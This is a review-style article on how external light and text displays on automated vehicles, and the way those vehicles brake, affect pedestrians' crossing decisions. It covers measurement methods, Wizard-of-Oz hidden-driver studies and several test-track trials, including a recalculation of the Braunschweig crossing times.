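# External and internal human-machine interfaces on automated vehicles: what field studies show about pedestrian crossing decisions

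## The signals, the crossing decision and how researchers measure it

An automated vehicle (AV) is a car that drives itself. Pedestrians meet AVs mainly at crossings, and where there are no traffic lights, someone has to work out who goes first. Pedestrians and human drivers often settle this informally. Rouchitsas and Alm (2019), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication*, list hand gestures, facial expressions and eye contact as the usual means. Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021), in the review *eHMI*, describe pedestrians who look for the driver's eyes before stepping out, even at a marked crossing. In an AV, the person behind the windscreen may be reading or asleep, or there may be nobody there.

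The car's movement still gives other road users information, mainly through its speed, its distance and how early and how hard it brakes. Researchers call this implicit communication. *Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* (Wilbrink, Cieler and colleagues, 2023) points out that this information reaches everyone nearby and that pedestrians have to interpret it. Explicit communication is a signal that somebody gives on purpose, such as a turn indicator, a wave or a lit message.

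Researchers have not agreed on how much the missing driver matters. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, cite some researchers who think pedestrians decide from the car's motion alone and need no eye contact, and others who think contact with the driver is the best way to avoid an accident. If pedestrians mostly watch for braking, a lamp meant to replace cues from the driver may add little to a car that already brakes early and visibly.

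### What the car can show

An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a light, text, symbol or sound on the outside of the car meant for other road users. According to Rouchitsas and Alm, it can communicate the driving mode (whether the car is driving itself), the next manoeuvre (such as yielding or pulling away), and what the car has detected, especially whether it has detected the pedestrian. It can also give advice, such as "Walk" or "Safe to cross". Reviewers have discouraged this because several people may see the same display when the right action differs between them, but many prototypes gave advice. Messages can be worded from the car's or the pedestrian's point of view, as in Wilbrink and colleagues' contrast between "I am stopping" and "You can cross the street".

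External interfaces vary widely in form. Drive.ai put panels on its cars that read "Waiting for you to cross" beside a crosswalk symbol. The Swedish firm Semcon built a front display that shows a smile when the car yields, Jaguar Land Rover made headlights into eyes that turn toward the pedestrian, and Mitsubishi projected the car's intended path onto the road. When Rouchitsas and Alm surveyed these prototypes in 2019, they found no public results from controlled tests with human participants for any of them.

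Road trials have relied heavily on the light band, a strip of LEDs on the car's front or windshield. A static band shows only that the car is automated, while a dynamic band changes to show that the car will yield. Faas, Mattes and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Paradigm to Measure Street-Crossing Onset Time of Pedestrians in Video-Based Interactions*, compared these two messages using lamps on the roof. A steady blue-green light meant "automated", and an additional light above the windshield pulsed once every two seconds from the moment the car began to brake. Blue-green is a common choice because it has no established meaning in traffic. Izquierdo's team at the University of Alcalá in Spain instead used solid red while the car cruised and solid green once it slowed.

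Regulation lags behind the experiments. Wilbrink and colleagues reported in 2023 that the standards body SAE International had recommended a steady cyan lamp to mark automated driving, but that the United Nations lighting regulation R48, which many countries in Europe and Asia follow, did not permit additional signals of this kind. In the United States, the federal standard allowed white or amber light at the front of a vehicle.

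An internal human-machine interface (iHMI) is a screen or voice message inside the car meant for its occupants. Passengers who cannot watch a driver may want to know what the car is doing and what it has detected. In the Alcalá car, a 16-inch screen in front of the passenger displayed "autonomous mode activated", and later "pedestrian detected" over live video with a red box around the person on the kerb. Pedestrians do not see this screen. The framework *From HMI to HMIs* uses "iHMI" to mean the infotainment system instead.

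### Measuring a decision

Izquierdo and colleagues treat the decision to cross as a hidden state that becomes observable only after a delay, which varies from person to person. They therefore record the crossing event, the video frame in which the pedestrian enters the car's lane and so risks injury. Road markings make this frame unambiguous. However, it comes after the decision, and a car at 30 km/h travels about four metres in half a second.

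Other researchers have people report their willingness to cross while the car approaches. Participants may move a slider from 0 ("not at all willing") to 100, answer yes or no after each approach, or hold down a button for as long as they feel safe to cross. De Clercq and colleagues used the held button in a well-known virtual-reality task, which *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) takes as a model. Faas and colleagues object that a sliding scale is a poor fit for something a person either does or does not do, that a yes-or-no answer doesn't record timing, and that a button makes people judge deliberately what they normally do without thinking. They prefer to have participants actually step off a real or mocked-up kerb. However, a held button also records people changing their minds, which a single step does not.

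Pedestrians may recognise that a car will yield and still be unwilling to cross. Fuest, Schmidt and Bengler (2020), in *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behavior*, asked people to press a button once they understood whether the car would yield. In all 62 trials with a real car that braked smoothly, people judged correctly whether it would yield, but they would have crossed at that moment in only 32.

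Crossing initiation time is the time from a reference moment until the pedestrian sets off. Studies use different reference moments, so their times are not directly comparable. In their laboratory study, Faas and colleagues started the clock when the participant stepped onto a marked pavement and the video began, whereas an earlier test-track study by Faas timed the step relative to the moment the car stopped. Fuest and colleagues, who measured recognition rather than crossing, started the clock when the car was 40 m away. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, it ran from the start of the trial. Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, sent two cars past and counted from the moment the first had gone by, so a participant who set off before then got a negative time.

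Distance raises a similar problem. The space gap is the distance between car and pedestrian when the pedestrian decides to cross, but ten metres from a crawling car and ten metres from a fast one are very different risks. Time to collision (TTC) puts speed into the measure. It is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the car's current speed,

TTC = d / v,

that is, the seconds until impact if the car kept its speed. A car at 30 km/h covers 8.33 metres a second. At 40 m its TTC is 4.8 seconds, and at 20 m it is 2.4 seconds. Someone who walks 1.4 metres a second needs about 2.1 seconds to cross a lane three metres wide, so the first case leaves a comfortable margin and the second about a third of a second.

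The second formula concerns braking. A car that slows uniformly from speed v to a stop over a distance d has to decelerate at

a = v² / 2d.

A car braking at a constant rate from 30 km/h must decelerate at about 0.87 m/s² to stop in 40 m and 1.74 m/s² to stop in 20 m. These are the "gentle" and "aggressive" manoeuvres of the Alcalá experiment, for which Izquierdo and colleagues give 0.86 and 1.73 m/s². The stopping time is twice the distance divided by the initial speed, or 9.6 seconds in the gentle case and 4.8 in the aggressive one.

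These formulas can give quite different numbers for the same step into the road. Suppose a pedestrian walks out six seconds into the gentle stop, and the car is going to halt exactly at her path. It is then 5.6 m away and doing about 11 km/h. Her crossing initiation time is plus 6 seconds if the clock started with the braking, and minus 3.6 seconds if it started at standstill. The TTC is 1.8 seconds, which looks alarming, but the car will not reach her if it keeps braking at the same rate. TTC leaves out braking, so for a yielding car it describes the danger if the car stopped slowing down. A low value may therefore reflect trust in the braking as easily as recklessness. Izquierdo and colleagues give a real case in which a pedestrian entered the lane with the car 8 m away at 14 km/h, a TTC of about two seconds. They also calculate how large the car appears to the pedestrian and how fast that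 apparent size grows, since people at a kerb do not directly see a distance divided by a speed.

An accepted gap is the opening between vehicles, or in front of one, that a pedestrian is willing to use. Schneider and colleagues offered gaps of one to five seconds between cars travelling at 30 or 50 km/h. A three-second gap is 25 m long at 30 km/h and nearly 42 m at 50 km/h, so a pedestrian who judges by distance will think the faster car leaves more time to cross, although both gaps last three seconds. The team also calculated post-encroachment time, which is the time between the pedestrian clearing the car's path and the car arriving there. A negative value means a collision.

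Researchers also ask people how safe they felt, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Questionnaires capture things that sensors don't, such as trust, but people's answers are subject to bias, and a person can report feeling safer without starting to cross any sooner.

### From the video screen to the ordinary street

The setting of a study matters as much as what it measures. Of the 20 controlled studies that Rouchitsas and Alm tabulated in 2019, five used a physical prototype and the rest used a monitor or a virtual world. They noted that nobody had yet tested a fully working interface in real traffic. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025), Sun, Shi and colleagues listed eleven recent studies, three of them field experiments, and said it was still debated whether eHMIs are needed and when they should switch on.

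**Video** is the cheapest method. *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares designs using clips, and acknowledges that they lack full immersion and real-world risk. Video works well for testing whether people understand a signal or which of several they prefer, but the car in a clip cannot react to the viewer. Faas and colleagues had participants respond to video by taking a real step. They taped a pavement and a crosswalk to the laboratory floor and hid pressure sensors under the pavement. A participant who set off too soon saw a red screen with the words "not safe to cross!" and repeated the trial.

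**Simulators** place the pedestrian inside a virtual scene. In a headset, the display moves with the wearer's head. In a CAVE, participants walk between large projection screens that adjust to their viewpoint, and they can see their own bodies. Both let people walk while researchers log their position, hesitation and virtual collisions, and the car behaves identically every time. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, examined 31 studies from 2010 to 2020. All used headsets, and all but two tested a single car facing a single pedestrian. The review lists the known distortions: people take more risks when nothing can hurt them, overestimate vehicle speed, and accept shorter times to contact. In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* the virtual car hit one participant in 17 of 18 trials of one type, and the researchers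 had to exclude that person from the analysis. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, use the term "behavioural gap" for the difference between what people do in a simulation and in the equivalent real situation.

A car that yields in every trial can also distort the results, in a simulator or on a road, because participants learn to cross without looking. Five of the 31 studies had this design. *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, a CAVE experiment, included some cars that did not yield, so participants had to check the car before crossing.

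Researchers disagree about whether these findings carry over to real roads. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a virtual-reality study of deaf and hard-of-hearing pedestrians, defends the method with evidence that people estimate a car's arrival time much the same on video as in real life. It also cites a comparison of video, virtual reality and hidden-driver cars that found only minor differences. Fuest and colleagues were more cautious. They ran one task in four versions (a headset, a real car, and films of each) and concluded that results from different set-ups can be compared only to a limited extent. People misread a deliberately confusing yielding manoeuvre in 77% of trials with the real car and 30% with the headset. The set-up may not explain the whole difference, since the groups differed in age and the recordings had no sound, but the difference is too large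 to ignore.

In **Wizard-of-Oz** studies, participants encounter a real car that they believe drives itself, while a concealed or disguised person drives it, often under a costume that looks like an empty seat. Distance, glare, engine noise and the car's mass are therefore real. Because a person is driving, the car's approach varies slightly between runs. Izquierdo and colleagues note that the deception works only on people outside the car, so researchers cannot use it to study passengers. Some of these studies also do not let participants cross. Fuest and colleagues let nobody walk in front of the car, for safety reasons, and Schneider and colleagues had participants on a test track take one step forward and stop. Such trials measure only the intention to cross. In other studies, participants do cross, so researchers can measure the crossing itself.

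Using an automated car on a closed or quiet road removes the deception. The computer can begin braking at the same distance for every participant, and the car's log supplies its position and speed. Researchers still limit the risk. At Alcalá, a backup driver sat hidden behind the sun visor, and in the test trials the car was going to stop whatever the pedestrian did. Izquierdo and colleagues kept that from the participants so that the approach would still feel risky. They criticise an earlier hidden-driver experiment because the pedestrian never crossed and so was never exposed to danger. Their own participants did enter the lane in front of a moving car, but they did so on cue, on a campus road, while being filmed.

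Studies on ordinary streets observe pedestrians who were not recruited. They may be late, with other people or looking at a phone, and the car could hit them. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in the survey *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, rate filming natural traffic as perhaps one of the most effective ways to study behaviour on the road. Filming shows who steps out and when, but seldom why. The same passer-by also rarely encounters the car again with its signal lights off, so researchers have to compare different people in slightly different traffic. Rouchitsas and Alm advise caution with two early studies of random passers-by because nobody had screened the participants and it was unclear whom they represented.

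## Road tests up to 2021: hidden drivers and the first displays

In 2015 California let companies test automated driving on public streets, but a human operator had to sit in the driver's seat. That made it hard to study how pedestrians behave when the seat is empty, so a group at Stanford University hid the driver in a costume that looked like a car seat.

In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid the driver in a car seat costume. They shaped the seat out of wire mesh, stiffened it with papier-mâché and pulled an ordinary seat cover over it. Around the head they used only black see-through fabric so that the driver could see out. He wore black clothes and gloves and steered with the bottom of the wheel, where people outside couldn't see his hands. The car, an electric Volkswagen Golf, had stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car". It also carried a laser scanner and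 cameras on the roof and radars on the front, none of which were used to drive it.

The main site was the exit of a campus car park, where cars cross a busy pavement and have to stop for people on foot. The driver waited nearby until a coordinator radioed him the direction, speed and distance of somebody walking towards the exit, then tried to arrive just as that person was about to cross. The team also drove the car round a campus traffic circle full of cyclists. Cameras recorded 67 people, 49 at the car park and 18 at the circle, and 30 people agreed to an interview afterwards.

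On the first day the driver drove carefully. On the second, to imitate an AV with unreliable pedestrian detection, he approached faster, stopped later, and briefly moved off again after a full stop, just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided the car by walking round it, both on the second day. Others slowed down or stopped for a moment when the car restarted, then crossed. One interviewee said a human driver who behaved like this would have annoyed them far more.

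Rothenbücher and colleagues concluded that most pedestrians will behave normally in front of a driverless car, and that designers may not need special lights to replace the driver's gaze. They suggest that pedestrians already have practice, because they often cannot see drivers at night. The evidence that pedestrians behaved normally is fairly thin, because the researchers judged this by watching the footage together, mostly from the paths people walked, and had no comparison runs with a visible driver. The pedestrians also had the right of way, and the car was only leaving a car park, so they had much less to decide than someone facing a car at 30 or 50 km/h.

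### Displays that people saw but did not use

The Stanford car had no eHMI. At about the same time, a team at Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Lab put displays on the front of a van disguised to look driverless. One display advised pedestrians with a walk or don't-walk symbol, and the other informed them of the van's speed. Neither display made a statistically significant difference to how long the 50 participants took to decide, compared with no display.

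The interviews help to explain why. Michael Clamann, who worked on the study, presented the answers in a set of slides, *Did It See Me?* (2017). While 76% of participants said they saw the display, only 12% said they used it to decide. The team also asked for the main piece of information behind the decision, and people could evidently name more than one. The van's distance came up in 56% of answers, its speed in 46%, traffic density in 24% and the display in 4%, or two people if all 50 answered. Yet 46% agreed that a display makes the decision easier, so people may well like having a display that they do not rely on.

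*Making driverless cars safe for pedestrians* (Clamann, 2017) gives a practical reason to doubt text displays in particular. For people to read "safe to cross" from 100 feet (about 30 m), the usual standard for fixed crossing signals in the United States, the letters must be at least six inches high. That takes a screen nearly four feet wide, and probably a bigger one on a moving vehicle. A car at 50 km/h covers those 30 m in just over two seconds. By the time the words are legible, the pedestrian has usually had time to watch the car itself. Clamann also asks what "safe to cross" would mean on a four-lane road, where the car displaying the message has no control over traffic in the next lane.

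A sign that only identifies the car as automated avoids these problems because it gives no advice. Rodríguez Palmeiro tested such signs on a closed road for a 2017 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles*. A man sat in the driver's seat, in some runs reading a newspaper, while the passenger beside him drove with a joystick. In some runs the car had "self-driving" signs on the roof, or on the bonnet and sides. Each of the 24 participants encountered this car and an ordinary one, from the left and from the right.

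The researchers measured the critical gap, roughly the smallest opening in front of a car that a person would still use to cross, and asked participants to rate their stress. Neither measure differed significantly between the versions of the car. However, most participants had noticed the differences in appearance, and most said these had influenced them. The Delft participants' reports of being influenced therefore did not match their critical gaps or stress ratings. At Duke, most people had said they did not use the display, and their decision times were consistent with this.

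Perhaps the influence was real but differed between participants. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, the journal article that followed in 2018, Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues start from the idea that a driver who reads and makes no eye contact could make pedestrians more stressed and more cautious. According to a summary by SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute that supported the work, they also considered that pedestrians might assume an AV always yields and accept shorter gaps. If participants were split between these reactions, the average would hardly change.

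When 24 people are each compared with themselves, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The Delft result therefore makes a large effect of the sign unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one.

### The case for movement alone

By 2019 some researchers were asking whether cars needed these displays at all. In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore and colleagues (2019) drove a hidden-driver car with no display lights, text or symbols through everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing unusual about the car, but all crossed in front of it. Moore and colleagues argue that the car's motion already works as an interface, an "implicit eHMI", and may be enough for routine encounters.

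Research on braking supports their argument. *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Risto and colleagues in which pedestrians perceived early, continuous slowing as safer. Pedestrians are used to seeing cars slow down, but a pulsing cyan lamp is new to them.

Everyone crossed, but pedestrians cross in front of yielding cars every day. The study also had no runs with a display, so it cannot show whether a signal would have helped people cross sooner or more comfortably. Some pedestrians never noticed that the car looked driverless, so their behavior is weak evidence of how people act when they know nobody is driving. Moore and colleagues limit their claim to routine encounters, which leaves out the ambiguous ones where a signal would be most useful.

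In a parking area, a car already moving at walking pace has little speed left to lose, so pedestrians can find it hard to tell whether it is yielding. *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI* (Hensch, Neumann and colleagues, 2019), from Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany, reports a trial of light signals on a Wizard-of-Oz car, with such shared spaces in mind. In this trial and several others from those years, passers-by often overlooked the lights unless they were conspicuous.

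Pedestrians did change their behaviour in another hidden-driver study, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), in which researchers used the seat costume in the Netherlands and observed 130 people. This need not contradict the Stanford result, because people can walk a normal path across the road and still look longer at the car or hesitate before they set off. The Stanford team saw hesitation too.

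### Feeling safer without setting off sooner

Two later experiments compared more closely how people feel about a signal and what they do in response. Both used lights, which avoid the problem of making text legible.

Faas, Mathis and Baumann (2020), in *External HMI for self-driving vehicles*, had 59 people meet a car that posed as driverless. (This is a different experiment from Faas's video study with the taped crosswalk.) Some participants met the car at an intersection without traffic lights and the others in a parking lot. Everyone experienced five versions of the eHMI:

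- no eHMI
- a light showing that the car was driving itself
- the same light, plus a signal that the car had detected the pedestrian
- the same light, plus a signal that the car intended to yield
- all three messages together

At the intersection the car came from the left at 30 km/h, began to yield 25 m away and stopped 7 m short of the pedestrian. If it slowed evenly, it braked at about 1.9 m/s² and took 4.3 seconds to stop. That is slightly harder than the braking the Alcalá team called "aggressive".

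With any of the four eHMIs, people felt significantly safer and trusted the car more than without one. Most of the improvement came from the simple light that marked the car as automated, which participants said explained why there was no driver. Adding a signal that the car intended to yield made it seem more transparent and intelligent, and people reported feeling even safer. The detection signal followed pedestrians as they crossed, to imitate eye contact, and participants called it an obvious gimmick. It did not further improve how people felt, and it made traffic flow worse.

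On average, people set off earliest when the car showed that it would yield and latest when it showed nothing, as expected, but none of the signals led to a significantly earlier start. One likely reason is that the car braked in the same way in every run. It stopped within four seconds, so anyone who waited for it to stop did not need the light. Faas and colleagues also found that pedestrians crossed in highly individual ways, which makes a small average difference hard to detect.

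Dey, Matviienko and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating the intention of an automated vehicle to pedestrians*, varied the braking as well. Their car stopped 5 m from the participant in one of three ways, and a light band was off, static or dynamic. Lau and colleagues give the distances:

| Braking pattern | Braking starts at | Braking distance | Deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, then a slow roll to the stopping point | 45 m | 16 m | 5.17 m/s² |
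| Gentle and continuous | 45 m | 40 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 24 m | 19 m | 5.17 m/s² |

The formula for uniform braking implies a starting speed of about 50 km/h for both the gentle and aggressive stops. The gentle stop took nearly six seconds and the aggressive one less than three. In the early pattern, the car would still have been moving at roughly 19 km/h when the hard braking ended, 29 m from the participant, and it then rolled slowly over the remaining 24 m. Labels such as "gentle" are not comparable between studies, since Dey's gentle stop was nearly three times as hard as the one at Alcalá.

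Participants reported being more willing to cross when the car braked early or gently and the dynamic band was on than when the car braked aggressively or did not brake. They also felt safer with the dynamic band than with no eHMI. According to Dey and colleagues, the light helped most when the car was slow enough not to be an obvious threat but fast enough to leave doubt about whether it would stop. The car seems to be in that range when it rolls slowly after braking early. When the light and the movement contradicted each other, participants relied on the movement.

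This result is more useful than a simple yes or no on eHMIs because it indicates when a light can make a difference. But the experiment measured willingness to cross, and nobody in it crossed the road. Willingness is closer to the feelings Faas's participants reported than to when they stepped out, and Faas and colleagues found no significant effect on the latter. Both results are early. Later test-track trials with light bands measured timing again, and some recorded earlier starts.

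### How far to trust the disguise

For a Wizard-of-Oz study, researchers can disguise the driver with a seat costume, put a false driver beside a hidden set of controls, or fit tinted glass. Tinted glass is simpler but less convincing, because it hides the driver without showing an empty seat. Dummy sensors and stickers help, because most pedestrians have no other way to recognise an AV.

The Stanford team interviewed people to find out whether they believed the car was driving itself. Interviewers first asked them to describe what had happened with the car, then how they thought it was moving, and only later whether they could tell that there was no driver, because asking about the driver at the start would have given the answer away. Of the 30 people interviewed, 26 thought the car was driving itself and 24 had noticed that the driver was missing. At least two people must therefore have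 thought the car was driving itself without noticing that the driver was missing, presumably because of the stickers and sensors. Two others suspected remote control.

That is a good rate, but the team did not interview 37 of the people it filmed, and the 30 who stopped to talk may have been the ones who found the car most interesting. In Delft, most participants believed that the car drove itself at least some of the time, but not necessarily in every run.

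Researchers also have to decide how much to tell people beforehand. The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a team led by Cornell Tech, which took the seat costume to several countries, found that announcing an AV test spoiled the results. People then expected to see something special, so the team chose to deceive them instead. Experiments with recruited participants, like those in Delft, can't avoid the problem entirely, because anyone who signs up for a study of self-driving cars will be watching for one. A car covered in sensors and stickers attracts attention even from people who were told nothing.

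Human braking is another weak point. In *Reproducibility of Driving Profiles* (2019), Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues had a driver hidden behind a seat cover repeat set trajectories and examined how closely he followed them. There, 98% of pedestrians understood what the car was going to do, so people can evidently understand that a car is yielding without perfect repetition. Measuring small differences in crossing time requires more consistent braking. If the driver in the Faas experiment had begun to brake half a second late, the car would have covered another 4 m and would have had to brake about 30% harder to stop at the same point. A pedestrian might respond to that change more than to any lamp. A driver who knows which signal is on may also unconsciously brake earlier or more softly in some conditions than in others.

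Using a trained human driver also limits what these studies can show. At Stanford, the driver first drove the route without the costume, then got used to wearing it, and then drove the route in costume with no pedestrians around, repeating each step until he was comfortable. This practice makes the method safe enough for a public place. But a person who steps out too early meets an attentive human who will brake for them, so the studies cannot show what happens when an AV fails to see somebody. They also cannot show how people respond to the driving style of a real AV. Rothenbücher and colleagues knew of no standard for how AVs drive, and they trained their driver to accelerate in a way that would draw attention because they wanted people to notice the car. Their pedestrians were reacting to a cautious human's imitation of an AV. On the second day, when the driver made a false start, two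 people decided to walk round the car.

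## Light bands on test tracks: Munich, Braunschweig and Orbassano

By 2021 there was decent evidence that pedestrians like a light signalling that an automated vehicle will yield, but little evidence that it makes them cross sooner. Faas had timed real crossings and found no significant gain, and Dey had measured only willingness to cross. Three later trials with real cars measured timing again. In Munich and Braunschweig, people set off earlier with a pulsing light, but in Orbassano, near Turin, the light made no measurable difference.

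All three trials used versions of a cyan light band mounted on the car. The band was designed in interACT, an EU-funded project on how AVs should communicate with other road users. In the intention-based version, the whole band pulses slowly, which means "I am giving way". In the perception-based version, only a short segment lights up and follows the pedestrian along the band, which means "I saw you". The moving segment resembles the detection signal that Faas's participants had called a gimmick.

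interACT's own tests had pointed in different directions. Loew, Graefe and colleagues (2022), whose paper *Go Ahead, Please!* reports the Munich trial, summarise them. In a pedestrian simulator at Leeds, people set off sooner with the pulsing band than with no signal, but sooner still when the car flashed its headlights, which the Leeds team put down to familiarity. In BMW's simulator, the lights did not differ in their effect on crossing times when participants met them without an explanation. Once the researchers had explained them, people set off sooner with the pulsing band. An earlier Munich test on a track found no significant difference between the lights.

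### Munich: a shorter pause at the kerb

The Munich trial took place on the university's grounds, among other road users. The driver and a co-driver sat under seat covers in a BMW i3s. The 30 participants were 19 to 30 years old, most of them students, and believed they were helping to test the accuracy of a phone's GPS tracking. They walked a fixed loop and stopped at marks on the ground until an experimenter told them to go on. The experimenter was in radio contact with the driver, so the team could bring the car and the pedestrian together at one of two spots without revealing the trial's purpose. Each participant met the car twelve times, three with no light and three with each of three lights. Two of the lights were the interACT bands, and the third combined the pulsing band with a lamp at the top of the windscreen that shone straight at the pedestrian.

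The car approached at 20 km/h. When it was 7 m away, the driver began to brake and the co-driver used a tablet to switch on the light. Crossing initiation time was the time from that moment until the participant visibly bent a leg to walk into the road.

| Light | Mean time (s) | Standard deviation (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.13 |
| Segment that follows the pedestrian | 1.71 | 1.17 |
| Pulsing band and lamp | 1.54 | 0.95 |
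| Pulsing band | 1.41 | 0.82 |

People set off significantly earlier with the pulsing band (p = 0.002) and with the band and lamp together (p = 0.031) than with no light. With the moving segment they set off 0.59 seconds earlier on average, but this difference was not significant. The overall effect size, partial eta squared, was 0.23. This is the share of the variation in crossing times that the lights account for after excluding other sources, such as some people being slower than others. Researchers conventionally call values above 0.14 large.

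The degrees of freedom in the published test correspond to a sample of 23, not 30. The team analysed encounters at only one of the two spots because those at the other did not run smoothly enough to use. It also excluded one participant who paid no attention to traffic. The trial found no effect for the moving segment, but it may have been too small to detect one.

The distances in the paper make the main result harder to interpret. The car stopped 4 m from the participant, which left it 3 m to brake from 20 km/h. That takes just over a second at about 5.1 m/s², as hard as the aggressive stop in Dey's experiment. But the Munich driver used regenerative braking, which normally slows a car far more gently, so the real stop probably took longer. If the figures are right, the average participant set off after the car had stopped, even with the best light. The light would then have shortened a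 pause in front of a stationary car. This would improve traffic flow slightly, but it is a different benefit from helping someone judge a moving car.

The car also stopped in all twelve encounters, so participants may have learned to walk out regardless of the light, as Loew and colleagues concede. That should have narrowed the gap between light and no light, but a gap of 0.89 seconds remained. The manual switching is a bigger concern, because if the co-driver pressed the button a quarter of a second early, the light would have come on that much before the braking, and nothing in the procedure would have corrected it.

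Of the 29 people interviewed afterwards, 27 had noticed each of the bands but only 13 had noticed the lamp, and three of those 13 took it for a camera. Thirteen people chose the moving segment as the easiest light to understand, and ten chose it as the hardest. Twenty-one said that they had always known what the car was about to do. Sixteen gave the braking as a reason and eleven the light. The team asked people how confident they had felt with each light but not without one, so the high ratings (3.9 to 4.3 out of 5) cannot show that the lights made anyone feel safer.

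Some participants described the cyan light as green. This undermines the purpose of a neutral colour, because pedestrians may well take green as permission to walk.

### Braunschweig: one light, two ways of braking

Lau and colleagues ran their trial on a closed track at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig, with 43 participants. A hidden driver drove a Mercedes people carrier with blackout foil on the front windows and a dummy antenna on the roof. A laser scanner on the far side of the road recorded the positions of the van and the pedestrian 20 times a second. When the scanner detected the van 27.5 m from the pedestrian's path, a computer wirelessly switched the light band from steady to pulsing. This timed the signal more exactly than a co-driver with a tablet could, although a person still operated the brakes.

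The van came from the right, so the pedestrian did not have priority. Lau and colleagues present this as a difference from earlier trials, including Munich, but according to the Munich paper, the car there also came from the right.

The van approached at 30 km/h in every trial and, when it yielded, stopped 7.5 m short of the pedestrian's path. In the early braking pattern, the driver began to brake 27.5 m from the path and slowed at 1.73 m/s² over 4.8 seconds. In the late pattern, he began at 20 m and slowed at 2.77 m/s² over 3.0 seconds. The early pattern was the gentler of the two, but the Alcalá team called the same deceleration aggressive. The light band was off, steady (the static eHMI) or pulsing (the dynamic eHMI). Each participant experienced all six combinations of braking pattern and band state once, plus two trials in which the van did not yield and its band was off.

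Participants set off after 1.52 seconds on average with the pulsing band, 2.50 seconds with no light and 2.66 seconds with the steady band. The difference between the steady band and no light was not significant. The partial eta squared for the light was 0.65, far larger than in Munich. The braking pattern had an even larger effect (0.85). People set off after 1.71 seconds when the van braked late and 2.75 seconds when it braked early. Light and braking did not interact significantly (F = 1.22, p = 0.29, partial eta squared 0.03), so the light's effect was about the same in both braking patterns.

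Neither the light nor the braking affected how long people took to walk across the 5.2 m road. The team took this as a sign that nobody hurried, as an unsure pedestrian might have.

### The same crossings on one clock

People apparently set off a second sooner in front of a van that braked later and harder, the opposite of what Lau and colleagues had expected. They suggest that strong braking close by is easier to see. A simpler explanation is that they counted crossing time from the start of braking, which came 7.5 m further down the road in the late pattern. At 30 km/h the van takes 0.9 seconds to cover that distance, so the clock started 0.9 seconds later.

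With 0.9 seconds added to the late times, all crossings are timed from the moment the van is 27.5 m away. The paper doesn't report separate times for the steady band, but they can be calculated from its averages.

| Band | Early braking (s) | Late braking, as published (s) | Late braking, from the 27.5 m point (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 3.06 | 1.94 | 2.84 |
| Steady | about 3.2 | about 2.1 | about 3.0 |
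| Pulsing | 1.96 | 1.08 | 1.98 |

On this common clock, people start crossing about 0.2 seconds sooner with late braking when the band is off or steady, and no sooner when it pulses. With the band off, the published standardised difference between the braking patterns was 1.09, meaning that the average difference was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the differences. On the common clock, the standardised difference is about 0.2, which is too small to distinguish from chance with a sample of 43. The paper's finding that the pulsing light and late braking together produced the fastest start does not hold on this clock either.

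The correction does not change the light's effect within each braking pattern, because it adds the same 0.9 seconds to all the late-braking times, with or without the light. With late braking, the pulsing began 0.9 seconds before the braking, and people set off 0.86 seconds earlier than they did without the light. With early braking, the pulsing and the braking began together, and people still set off 1.10 seconds earlier, so the benefit did not depend on the light starting first.

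People set off about two seconds after the band began pulsing (1.96 and 1.98 seconds in the two conditions), whether the van started to slow at that moment or 0.9 seconds later. They seem to have responded to the light and paid little attention to when the van braked. Two seconds may also be close to the minimum for this design. The band glowed steadily before it pulsed, and each pulse lasted 1.5 seconds, so participants had to watch much of a cycle to be sure it had changed. A quicker pulse might have brought people out sooner.

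Based on these average times, the typical participant with the band off waited until the van was 9 or 10 m away and had clearly slowed, to about 11 km/h, in both braking patterns. With the pulsing band, the typical participant set off when the van was 13 to 15 m away and still travelling at 18 or 19 km/h.

With late braking and a pulsing band, seven of the 43 participants set off before the van had begun to brake. It was still travelling at 30 km/h and was 20 to 27.5 m away, a TTC of 2.4 to 3.3 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs 3.7 seconds to cross a road 5.2 m wide, so if the light had been wrong and the van had kept going, these people would still have been in the road when it arrived. Dey's participants had relied on the car's movement when the light contradicted it, but in Braunschweig there was no contradiction to notice because the van's movement had given no information for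 nearly a second.

The same group had tried to avoid this problem in an earlier online experiment. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (Lau, Jipp and Oehl, 2022), the pulsing started 25 m from the pedestrian so that neither the light nor the braking would have an advantage.

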